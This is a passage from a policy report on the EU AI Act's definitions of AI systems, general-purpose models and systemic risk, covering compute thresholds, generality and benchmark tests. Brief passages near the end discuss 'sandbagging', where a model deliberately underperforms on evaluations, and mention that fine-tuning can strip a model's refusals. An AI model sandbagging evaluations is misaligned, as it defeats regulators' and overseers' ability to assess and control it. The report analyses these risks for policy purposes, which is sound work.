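| Orchestration | Fixed sequence | No set end | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 |

The pilot gave different ratings to two systems that would both count as AI systems under Article 3(1). GraphRag_Ollama, a tool for reasoning over data, got the lowest rating for environment, orchestration and human involvement, while an application called Letta got the highest for all three. Most developers kept AutoGen's default settings, which shows how much the makers of a framework influence the autonomy of systems built with it. Composio was an exception, as it consistently ran code outside the protected container that AutoGen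 uses by default.

Ten applications from one framework make a small sample. Overall agreement between the raters was 0.64, but they agreed least about actions, which matter a great deal for the harm an agent can do. This was partly because developers add their own tools, which do not appear in the framework's settings. Human involvement was easier to score, but the scores are harder to interpret because an application may consult its user through one agent while several others work unsupervised. Cihon and colleagues also question whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more or less autonomous than one that needs it for every mouse click.

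If a regulator adopted these settings as its test, Goodhart's law would quickly apply. Under AutoGen's "always" setting, an agent requests human input after each step, but it may continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. A developer could therefore comply with a rule requiring "always" even if no person responded to the requests.

### What the wording prompted

There is some direct evidence that the AI Act, along with other official definitions, influenced which kind of autonomy the code-inspection study measured. Cihon and colleagues quote the Act's explanation of autonomy and state that their work "builds on regulatory definitions of decision autonomy", meaning a system's ability to implement decisions without human oversight. They set aside wider notions of agency for that reason.

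The evidence that the AI Act is why the paper measures autonomy at all is much weaker. The paper takes the idea of levels from fields such as driving and medical robotics, and it cites NIST guidance from 2005 alongside the Act. Its publication date is also misleading. It appeared in February 2025, the month Article 3(1) began to apply, but its acknowledgements mention a workshop held in 2024. Researchers were already rating agents by the length of the tasks they could complete, without a statute requiring it.

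So far, Article 3(1) has most clearly affected research on definitions. Sun and colleagues list several projects that try to make the Act's terms usable, including a proposal by Tomić and Štimac to identify AI systems by their decision models, data and interface. This work would hardly exist in its present form without the Act, but it classifies systems rather than testing how they behave. Developers have no reason to measure an agent's autonomy to find out whether Article 3(1) covers it, since practically every agent meets the autonomy condition.

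Public money may have more influence on testing. The European Commission mentions that a recent call for tenders on AI safety includes a contract lot for evaluating the safety and security of AI agents. The scope of that work depends on the term "AI agent", which the Act does not define.

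## "General-purpose AI model" and the problem of measuring generality

The European Commission expects the AI Act to reach AI agents mainly through the general-purpose models inside them, so the Act's coverage of agents depends largely on which models fall into that category. The Act describes the category in words but gives no test for it. In July 2025 the Commission adopted a numerical proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. Three months later the Commission's science service published a method for measuring generality directly, and the two approaches classify many models differently.

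Most providers of general-purpose models must document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Only providers of models with "systemic risk", a status the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP of training compute, must also test for serious dangers and reduce them. Because only a general-purpose model can have that status, a model that isn't general-purpose is subject to neither set of duties, however dangerous it is.

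### A description without a test

Article 3(63) of the EU AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other systems. The definition applies regardless of how the provider markets the model, but excludes models used for research or prototyping before release. It mentions self-supervised training, in which a model learns by predicting missing parts of unlabeled data, as a typical feature but does not require it. EU legislators left this wording unchanged when they amended the Act in July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the law, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

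The definition in Article 3(63) requires both breadth and competence, but a model can have one without the other. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) treats generality as the range of tasks a model performs, rather than how capable it is compared with its contemporaries, so an old or small model can be general without being especially good at anything. The Act doesn't specify how many tasks make a wide range, how much two tasks must differ to be distinct, or how well a model must perform each task.

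Three recitals in the Act's preamble describe general-purpose AI models by different criteria. Recital 97 bases the definition on what a model can do, especially its generality and competence across tasks. Recital 98 uses size, with a rough guide of at least a billion parameters and self-supervised training on "a large amount of data", which none of the three recitals quantifies. Recital 99 gives large generative models as a typical example because they can produce text, audio, images or video for many purposes.

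### From a billion parameters to 10^23 operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) follow recital 98. The Commission considered it unworkable to list the tasks a general model must perform and wanted a condition that small companies could check easily. Under paragraph 17, a model should normally count as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language (as text or audio), images from text, or video from text. The Commission calls this an "indicative criterion" and concedes that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

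The attraction of compute is that it merges model size and data into one number. For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines give the approximation

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The six comes from the way these networks learn. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

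Putting recital 98's billion parameters into the formula gives 10^23 = 6 × 10^9 × D, so D is about 1.7 × 10^13. The criterion therefore effectively defines "a large amount of data" as roughly 17 trillion tokens for a model of this size.

A few months earlier, the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, had proposed a threshold ten times lower, 10^22 FLOP, in its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025). This corresponds to 1.7 trillion tokens, and the AI Office likewise justified it as a typical amount of compute for a one-billion-parameter model. The European Commission explains in a footnote that it raised the figure after excluding several reference models trained with less than 10^23 FLOP. Academic groups and non-profit bodies had trained these models purely for research, so it judged them unrepresentative. It cites no finding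 that models trained with 10^22 FLOP lack generality. The threshold therefore reflects how companies currently train small models, and the same method would raise it again if they moved to larger datasets.

The annex to the guidelines lists the models that remained, without naming them:

| Model | Type | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Language | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 |
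| B | Image | 1 billion | Estimated from hardware use | 10^23 |
| C | Language | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| D | Language | 1.5 billion | 18 trillion | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| E | Language | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| F | Language | 2.5 billion | 12 trillion | 1.8 × 10^23 |
| G | Language | 2.6 billion | About 10 trillion | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| H | Language | 1 billion | Estimated from hardware use | 6.5 × 10^23 |

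The Commission calculated the compute used for models B and H by multiplying the number of processors by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. Model B took 200,000 processor-hours, or a little over eight days on a cluster of 1,000 processors. Many companies can afford that, so the threshold is low.

For models A and C, the proxy gives a different result from the recital it is meant to express. Model A has nearly four billion parameters, more than the one billion in recital 98, but falls below the criterion. Model C has fewer than a billion parameters but exceeds the criterion because its developer trained it on eleven times as much data. The Commission also accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, so the true figures for models B and C could be above or below the criterion.

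### When the number gives way

Under paragraph 20 of the guidelines, the definition takes precedence over the numerical criterion. A model that meets the criterion is not a general-purpose model if, "exceptionally", it lacks generality or cannot competently do a wide range of tasks, while one that misses the criterion still counts if, exceptionally, it has both properties.

In one of the Commission's examples, a developer trains a speech transcription model with 10^24 FLOP, ten times the threshold. The model also outputs text, so it meets both parts of the criterion, but it falls outside the definition if it can only transcribe speech competently. The Commission treats a text-to-speech model, a music generator and a sound-effects generator the same way. Models for playing chess or predicting the weather, also trained with 10^24 FLOP, don't meet the criterion if they don't generate language,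 or images or video from text.

Six of the Commission's ten examples rely on the exception in paragraph 20, because the models meet the criterion but still fall outside the definition. Two of them, an image upscaler and a model that fills in damaged pictures, arguably don't meet the criterion. The Commission says the upscaler does because it "can generate images", but paragraph 17 requires the images to be generated from text. The consultation draft covered image generation of any kind, so these examples may be left over from it.

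In all six cases, the developer trained the model "specifically" for one task, and the Commission concludes that if the model can do only that, it is narrow. It does not explain how a provider would show this, or how to classify models that fall in between. A transcriber that handles forty languages, translates between them, identifies speakers and summarises meetings could be said to perform one task, four or several dozen, and the guidelines don't specify how to count them. Programming is harder to classify. The AI Office had suggested in its draft that a model trained only on code could fall outside the definition, because coding was "a narrow set of tasks". The Commission dropped that example from the final text and specified that "text" includes code. The status of a pure coding model is therefore unclear, and coding agents can now write programs to do much of what people do on a computer.

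### Measuring what a model can do

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, asked outside researchers whether regulators could test generality directly. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) breaks Article 3(63) into four questions: which abilities matter, how to test each one, what counts as competence, and how to combine the results.

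For the abilities they turned to psychology. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies many intelligence tests, arranges human abilities in a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top. An earlier study had adapted it into a list of 14 abilities relevant to AI. Burden and colleagues chose four of these as a minimum set:

- attention and search, or finding the items in a stream of information that meet certain criteria;
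- comprehension and compositional expression, or understanding ideas and putting them into words or another medium;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, or generalising from examples and instructions;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

They acknowledge that other choices would be defensible. The ten abilities they set aside include planning and acting, modelling other minds, and judging one's own confidence, which matter a great deal in research on agents and loss of control. A model could therefore gain many of the abilities that worry safety researchers without any change in its generality score.

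The study tests the four abilities with a procedure called Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe). An ordinary benchmark reports the percentage of questions a model gets right, which depends heavily on how hard the questions are. ADeLe instead rates each question by how much of each ability it demands, so a question might rate low on searching but high on reasoning. A language model assigns the ratings by following written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked its work. The questions number more than 16,000 and come from existing benchmarks.

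The evaluator then runs the model on the collection and scores one ability at a time. To find the success rate at level 3 of reasoning, the evaluator takes the questions rated 3 for reasoning and discards any rated above 3 for another ability, so that a wrong answer probably reflects weak reasoning. The model's score for an ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model answers 80% of level-3 reasoning questions correctly, 50% at level 4 and 15% at level 5, its reasoning score is 4.

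A useful check on these scores is to train a second program on the same ratings and test how well it forecasts which new questions a model will answer correctly. Burden and colleagues report that these forecasts routinely reach 0.85 or more on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1.

The last step combines the scores into one measure of generality. The study sets out three averages without prescribing any of them. For n scores s₁ to sₙ, they are:

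- arithmetic mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n
- geometric mean: (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)^(1/n)
- harmonic mean: n / (1/s₁ + 1/s₂ + … + 1/sₙ)

The arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means differ in how much a high score in one domain can offset a low score in another. A model that scores 5 in three domains and 1 in the fourth has an arithmetic mean of 4.0, a geometric mean of 3.3 and a harmonic mean of 2.5. A regulator who thinks that one serious gap disqualifies a model would choose the harmonic mean. The study also considers setting a pass mark for each domain and requiring, for example, three passes out of four.

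### What the scores show

Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models. The table shows the arithmetic means for ten of them and whether each would qualify at three possible thresholds. The "distilled" models are smaller ones that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its reasoning model R1.

| Model | Mean score | Qualifies at 3.5 | Qualifies at 4.0 | Qualifies at 4.5 |
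|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.2, 90 billion | 3.63 | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek distilled, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | No | No | No |
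| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 1.61 | No | No | No |

The choice of average hardly matters for these models, because each is about equally good in all the domains. The threshold matters far more. Eight of the 15 models qualify at 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues leave the threshold to the authorities, but they suggest that 4.0 captures the models people intuitively think of as general-purpose. They give GPT-4o as an example, although its score in their own figures is 3.90, which is below that threshold.

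GPT-3.5-Turbo belongs to the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, which prompted the rules for general-purpose models, yet it fails at every threshold between 3 and 4, the range the study concentrates on. Its three averages are 2.30, 2.28 and 2.26, so its abilities are at least as evenly spread as o1's. Within these four domains, it is about as broad as o1 but less capable. A threshold on the average mostly measures how capable a model is, and breadth affects the result mainly through the choice of domains.

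The scale also needs a reference point before a threshold on it can represent "competently". Burden and colleagues propose calibrating it to human performance, so that one person in 1,000 could solve a level-3 task. A threshold of 4.0 would then correspond to tasks that one person in 10,000 can solve, which is a very strict reading of "competently". The scores in the table do not yet use this calibration, and the upper levels would be hard to calibrate because confirming a level-5 task would take around 100,000 participants. They suggest testing people on questions of middling difficulty and extrapolating.

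### Counting tasks, or teaching new ones

Before the Act was final, *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) compared four other ways to decide whether a system is general-purpose: how many distinct tasks it can do, how well it does them, how easily it takes on new ones, and whether it develops abilities it was not trained for.

Counting tasks is the measure of generality closest to the wording of Article 3(63), but the count depends on who wrote the list. The American occupational database O\*NET contains about 19,500 job tasks, or 300 if one uses its broader categories. In the longer list, "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them are separate tasks. The measure must also account for how well a model performs each task, because a crude autocomplete program could in principle write a complex report, though a very bad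 one. Unplanned abilities are a poor basis for a legal test, since developers cannot always identify them in advance.

The JRC framework is a version of the performance approach that measures underlying abilities instead of tasks. This avoids the counting problem, because nobody has to decide whether recommending and advising are different tasks. The framework considers adaptability only in an early step, which removes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks.

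Adaptability arguably fits the legal text better than Uuk and colleagues could have known in 2023. They describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on the language model GPT-3, whose players found they could reach the model's other abilities with the right prompts. Article 3(63) applies regardless of how a provider markets a model, so a general model sold as a game still counts as general. Testing whether a system can pick up an unfamiliar task from an instruction or a few examples would identify such a model as general and exclude the speech transcriber. Regulators would have to limit how much help the test allows, because a developer can adapt almost any large network to a new task with enough retraining.

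All of these tests take more work than calculating compute. Uuk and colleagues cite a survey in which 45% of EU start-ups believed that an early draft's definition covered their systems and 13% were unsure. A number that a small company can calculate itself is appealing in that situation.

### How well compute tracks generality

Within one family of models, compute predicts scores well. The LLaMA models that Burden and colleagues tested score 1.61 at one billion parameters, 2.35 at three billion, 2.63 at eleven billion and 3.63 at 90 billion. The gains then shrink, and the 405-billion model scores only 0.10 more than the 90-billion one.

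Between families the relationship is much looser. DeepSeek's distilled 14-billion-parameter model outscores LLaMA's 405-billion one, which has 29 times as many parameters, partly because the smaller model learned from a much stronger one. The European Commission lets developers leave out the compute used to train such a "parent" model, so the official figure barely reflects the capability that distillation adds. This exclusion probably doesn't affect the 14-billion model's own status, since a model of that size passes 10^23 FLOP after about 1.2 trillion training tokens, fewer than the stated count for any language model in the annex. It matters more for very small models.

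Counterexamples also exist on both sides of the 10^23 line. The annex's Model A falls below it. Its size and training data match those of Phi-3-mini, which Microsoft presented in 2024 as small enough to run on a phone and a rival to GPT-3.5. If that is the model, then a system comparable to GPT-3.5, which prompted the rules, falls outside their main criterion. The counterexamples above the line are the transcriber, the other single-purpose models and some weak general ones. Model H, with a billion parameters, used 6.5 times the threshold amount of training compute, while the LLaMA model of the same size scores 1.61, far below 3.0, the lowest threshold in the JRC study's preferred range.

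The compute figure alone does not measure breadth, since a developer can use 10^24 FLOP to train a model on weather data as easily as on the contents of the internet. The Commission's criterion addresses breadth through its condition on outputs. It justifies this condition by arguing that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. For models trained on ordinary text, this is a sensible shortcut, and its errors do little harm because they mostly affect whether a small developer has to write documentation.

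The errors are more serious when a model is narrow and dangerous. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, used about 10^24 FLOP in training, ten times the threshold. Its outputs are not language, so the criterion does not indicate that it is general-purpose, and the Commission's example of a model for physical systems suggests the same. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could nevertheless designate it as posing systemic risk. The Commission would first have to treat it as general-purpose, presumably under the second half of paragraph 20. A regulator worried about engineered proteins would therefore have to argue about how many distinct tasks protein design involves, which has little to do with the danger.

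### Research that a definition called for

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) study is a documented case of a legal term prompting research. After negotiators agreed on the Act in December 2023, the JRC began an internal study of the technical questions in its chapter on general-purpose models, and concluded that they needed further scientific work. From September 2024 to June 2025 it ran a pool of 15 outside experts in close collaboration with the AI Office. In October 2025 it published six of their studies, with the stated aim of informing how the EU implements the Act. They cover generality, compute thresholds, modified models, high-impact capabilities, safety benchmarks and a model's reach. The editors say in print that the JRC commissioned the work to address questions raised by the Act, which is much stronger evidence of the law's influence than timing alone.

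The law had a narrower influence on the substance. ADeLe comes from separate academic work on predicting how AI models will perform, and the list of 14 abilities comes from a 2021 study of AI and jobs. The legal term led researchers to select four abilities as a minimum for generality and to try to turn a profile of scores into a yes or no. This changed the research question from how abilities vary to where to put a threshold. That version then reached an academic audience through *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, a paper on the same framework listed in the 2025 programme of the machine learning conference NeurIPS.

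The Commission does not appear to have adopted the framework so far. Its experts contributed to the July 2025 guidelines, but those rely on compute. The AI Office said in its draft that benchmarks were "still too immature" for the purpose, and in a footnote to the final text the Commission says only that it may take them into account in future. The Commission has also been slow to revise its compute figures. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April 2026 it had not committed to updating the higher threshold for systemic risk, although experts and EU governments had urged it to.

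People have begun to treat the proxy as the definition. In their collection of official definitions, Sun and colleagues quote the Commission as saying that a general-purpose model "is defined as" any model above 10^23 FLOP with the listed outputs. In the guidelines, this is an "indicative criterion", and the definition appears above it. Specialists on the Act's terminology made this mistake, so busy compliance departments probably will too.

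There is no comparable evidence that the term has changed what developers test. To apply the criterion, a company needs to estimate its training compute and list what its model can output, but it does not need to evaluate the model's abilities. Only providers that exceed the threshold and want to use the exception in paragraph 20 have a reason to run such tests. They benefit if their model does badly outside its main task, and they can produce that result by testing carelessly or by training the model to refuse other work. Burden and colleagues discuss the related problem of "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, and recommend controlled conditions to prevent it. If the Commission replaced compute with measured ability, every provider near the threshold would have the same reason to score low.

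## Systemic risk and the 10^25 FLOP threshold

The AI Act's heavier duties for general-purpose models apply only to those with "systemic risk". The Act defines this category by what the most advanced models can do. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the category, but the provider may try to rebut this.

### A moving definition and a fixed number

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the ones recorded in the most advanced models. The standard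 therefore rises whenever someone releases a more advanced model, and the European Commission confirms in its guidelines that the required level of capability is not fixed.

Suppose a model released this year can substantially help someone make a dangerous pathogen. In two years it will probably no longer be among the most advanced models, so under this relative standard it will no longer have high-impact capabilities, even though it can give the same help. One defence of the standard is that regulators know least about the newest models. Another is that defenders get better models too, which is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for pathogens.

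Under Article 51(2), by contrast, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than a fixed amount of compute, 10^25 FLOP. Reaching that threshold would take a little over three weeks on 10,000 of the processors that the Commission uses in one of its examples, running at half their peak speed (about 5.6 million processor-hours). As more companies can afford this, the presumption covers more models that are well behind the leaders. Better training methods let developers build advanced models with less compute, so some of those models may fall below the threshold. The Commission can adjust the threshold through secondary legislation.

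### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. Companies allocate compute well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate reaches the threshold. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and explains how the provider arrived at it. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting compute, because the Commission treats all later training of the model by the same provider as part of the same model's lifecycle.

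The provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities even though its training compute exceeds the threshold, but it bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission suggests submitting benchmark results, or forecasts of them based on how performance grows with scale. It will not accept the argument that safeguards have made the model safe, since in its view such a model still poses risks that the provider must keep managing. This is reasonable, because otherwise a provider could escape these duties by citing safeguards that nobody would then check. But it means that only evidence of limited capabilities helps a provider here, even if it can also show that its model is well controlled.

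The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must use the criteria in Annex XIII to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to high-impact capabilities. These criteria include the number of parameters, training data, compute, input and output types, and number of users. They also include autonomy and tool use, so the Commission could in principle designate a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP because it can work unsupervised for days with a browser and a terminal. The Commission would still have to show that the model is equivalent to the most advanced models, and it has no scale for measuring autonomy.

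Reach is the criterion least connected to capability. Annex XIII presumes a high impact on the market once a provider has made a model available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, so a widely used model could be classified as posing systemic risk even if its capabilities were mediocre. The JRC commissioned a separate study of reach as a criterion for systemic risk.

### Which operations count

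Recital 111 counts compute used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities "prior to deployment". The European Commission turns this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to those capabilities, and lists exceptions. The table applies the rule to a hypothetical developer.

| Activity | FLOP | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 7 × 10^24 | Yes | It directly updates the model's parameters |
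| Generating private synthetic data, 90% of it discarded | 1 × 10^24 | Yes | The developer needed the discarded samples to select the rest |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^24 | Yes | It updates the parameters and improves capabilities |
| Training a reward model that scores answers | 2 × 10^23 | No | The reward model is an auxiliary model |
| Experiments with training methods | 4 × 10^24 | No | They help only through what people learned from them |
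| Training a larger "parent" model for distillation | 2 × 10^25 | No | The Commission exempts parent models |
| Safety evaluations | 1 × 10^23 | No | They diagnose the model without improving it |
| Answering users' requests for a year | 3 × 10^25 | No | It happens after deployment |

The official figure is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, only about a sixth of the compute in the table. It is above the threshold, so the developer must notify the Commission. If the developer dropped the synthetic data and made one more small cut in compute, the model would fall below the threshold. The Commission also allows a 30% margin of error, so a developer that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith could have used 1.17 × 10^25.

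The guidelines' annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name, although it exempts the training of reward models and value functions, which are parts of it. The compute used for parameter updates clearly counts toward the threshold. Before each update, the model generates many attempts at a task, which can take more compute than the update itself. That compute should also count under the general rule, and the Commission's treatment of private synthetic data supports this, but a sentence in the annex saying so would remove the doubt.

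The larger omission is the compute a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models produce long chains of intermediate text before they answer, and often perform better when given more compute for this. Two services built on the same weights can therefore differ in capability but have the same official compute figure.

### When another company modifies the model

Companies often take an existing model and train it further. Under the guidelines, a company that does this normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the further training uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed amount because training a larger model on the same data takes more compute.

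Suppose a medical software company takes a freely downloadable model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and trains it further on clinical records with 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The company does not become a provider, because it used 13% of the original compute and the limit is a third, or 10^25 FLOP. But if the original developer has not disclosed its compute and the company cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The company would then exceed the limit and have to notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic risk. Companies that modify models therefore have a reason to prefer models whose developers publish their compute.

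Whether anyone must notify can also depend on who does the training. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and later adds 2 × 10^24, it must notify because its total is 1.1 × 10^25. If another company adds the same 2 × 10^24, it has used 22% of the original compute, which is less than one-third, so it is not normally a provider. The original developer's model stays at 9 × 10^24, so nobody has to notify, even though the resulting weights could be identical in both cases. The Commission could still intervene, since it calls the one-third rule "indicative" and bases it on whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

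Compute is a weak guide to that kind of change, because a short round of training can remove a model's learned refusals. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the JRC, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to assess the change in behaviour. A regulator could measure it directly, by comparing the two models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions. Or it could use proxies that are easier to measure, such as the fine-tuning method, compute and quantity of data, after running experiments to establish how well these predict the change. They set no threshold, and think no objective point exists at which an altered model becomes a different one.

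### A benchmark test for high-impact capabilities

Article 51(1) calls for "indicators and benchmarks" to identify high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) describe a method for identifying them in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another study the JRC commissioned to help implement the Act.

They start with criteria for choosing benchmarks. A benchmark should be widely accepted and publicly available, and should either measure general ability or add a skill that the others lack. Running it should cost no more than about $1,000 and take one person no more than three days. It must also be unsaturated, which they define by the three most capable models: if all three score within one percentage point of the maximum, the benchmark is saturated. They propose six benchmarks:

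- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects;
- GPQA-diamond, difficult science questions;
- MATH-level-5, the hardest problems in a set of competition mathematics;
- HumanEval, short programming exercises;
- SWE-bench Verified, real software faults to repair, cut down to 50 examples;
- MLE-bench, machine learning engineering tasks, in its "lite" version.

The next step is to reduce the scores to one number. The evaluator makes a table of models and benchmark results and rescales each column so that benchmarks with different averages and spreads are comparable. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, then finds the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most. Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret this first component as general capability. In their worked example, which uses 33 models and only the first four benchmarks, it accounts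 for 69% of the variation. With each result expressed as a fraction of 1, the score is:

Score = 3.27G + 2.60M + 2.30L + 1.98H − 5.25

where G is the result on GPQA-diamond, M on MMLU-Pro, L on MATH-level-5 and H on HumanEval.

The weights differ mainly because the benchmarks have different spreads. After rescaling, each contributes between 23% and 26%, so a plain average would give a similar ranking.

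The regulator would choose a reference model, and that model's score would be the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example, and nine of the 33 models match or exceed its score. The table shows six of the 33 models on either side of the threshold.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH-level-5 | HumanEval | Score | High-impact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79.2% | 66.2% | 95.2% | 97.0% | 3.11 | Yes |
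| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.3% | 55.1% | 66.2% | 88.4% | 1.83 | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.11 | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.99 | Yes (reference) |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.94 | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.52 | No |

For three of these models, the benchmark test and the compute threshold give opposite results. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 405B with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold. The parameter and token counts that DeepSeek and Alibaba published imply about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 and 8 × 10^24 for Qwen2.5-72B, both below it. With a lower reference score, Llama would meet the benchmark test, but it would still rank behind the other two models, which were trained with far less compute.

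To save effort, most models would not need the full test. The first step would screen out models that score below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The second would screen out those that score below 40% on GPQA-diamond or 45% on MATH-level-5, including Llama 3.1 405B.

The ranking is fairly stable. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed one benchmark at a time and compared the new order with the original, Kendall's tau was between 0.91 and 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. They acknowledge that some of the data are poor. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came near the bottom because it kept running out of space before answering. Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, has a mathematics score of 73.3%, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. That score is probably an error or one of the few missing values they filled in statistically.

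None of the four benchmarks in the worked example requires a model to use tools or carry out a long series of actions. The two benchmarks that do, SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, appear only in the recommended list. The worked example, which includes weights and a threshold, therefore does not measure the abilities that make a model useful as an agent.

### How quickly the benchmarks wore out

Hobbhahn and colleagues published their proposal in October 2025, using results from early that year, and recommended revising the benchmarks and threshold every six months. They already thought HumanEval might be saturated. By April 2026, the best scores on four of the six benchmarks were about 94% or higher. Claude Mythos Preview had scored 94.6% on GPQA-diamond and 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Mentat's *The benchmark ceiling*, which puts all frontier models between 91% and 95% on GPQA-diamond.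 In the proposal's own table, o3-mini scored 95.2% on MATH-level-5 and 97.0% on HumanEval. MMLU-Pro had more room for improvement, with a best score of 81.3% in the same table.

Whether these four are saturated depends on the maximum score. Under the one-point rule with a maximum of 100%, scores of 91% to 95% do not qualify. But benchmarks contain faulty questions, and the proposal lets the regulator lower the maximum to allow for them. In the older MMLU test, for example, about 6.5% of questions contain errors, according to Understanding AI, so a model that answers correctly would score only about 93%. GPQA-diamond no longer separates the leading models well, whether or not it meets the formal rule.

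Saturation also limits the combined score. A model with perfect results on all four benchmarks in the formula would score 4.90, so the best models would cluster just below that figure however much their capabilities differed. This is a serious weakness in a test for "the most advanced models", although a regulator could avoid it by replacing benchmarks on schedule.

Companies might also try to score badly on purpose. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect reputation to discourage this, because customers read the same benchmarks. They also propose that if the regulator gets much better performance with the same method, the regulator's result should prevail. Reputation is less of a deterrent once a benchmark is obsolete and customers stop paying attention to it.

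### Whether the threshold changed what companies do

If the 10^25 FLOP threshold influenced developers, the effect could appear in what they disclose, how large they make their models, or where they spend compute. All three have changed, but each change has a strong commercial explanation.

Many leading developers publish no compute figures. OpenAI withheld the training compute of GPT-4 in March 2023, nine months before EU negotiators agreed on the Act, citing competition and safety. Competition was still a concern in November 2026, when OpenAI released other training data and its chief scientist acknowledged in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (Pachocki, 2026). The law requires developers to give the Commission a figure, but the Commission must protect trade secrets, so a company can comply without telling the public anything.

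A notification is a direct effect of the law, because nobody would send one otherwise. But it shows only that a company calculated and reported its compute, not that the company trained its model differently.

The clearest case of a legal threshold affecting disclosure involves 10^26 FLOP rather than 10^25. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, disclosed that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, in many cases far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) connects the statement to the 10^26 threshold in US state laws and notes that Anthropic had been calling for a threshold of 10^25 since June. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that the figure includes reinforcement learning, and a commenter there pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to exceed it. The US threshold probably explains why Anthropic chose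 10^26 for the comparison. The statement does not show which models exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25, and it also helped Anthropic argue that compute is a poor measure of capability.

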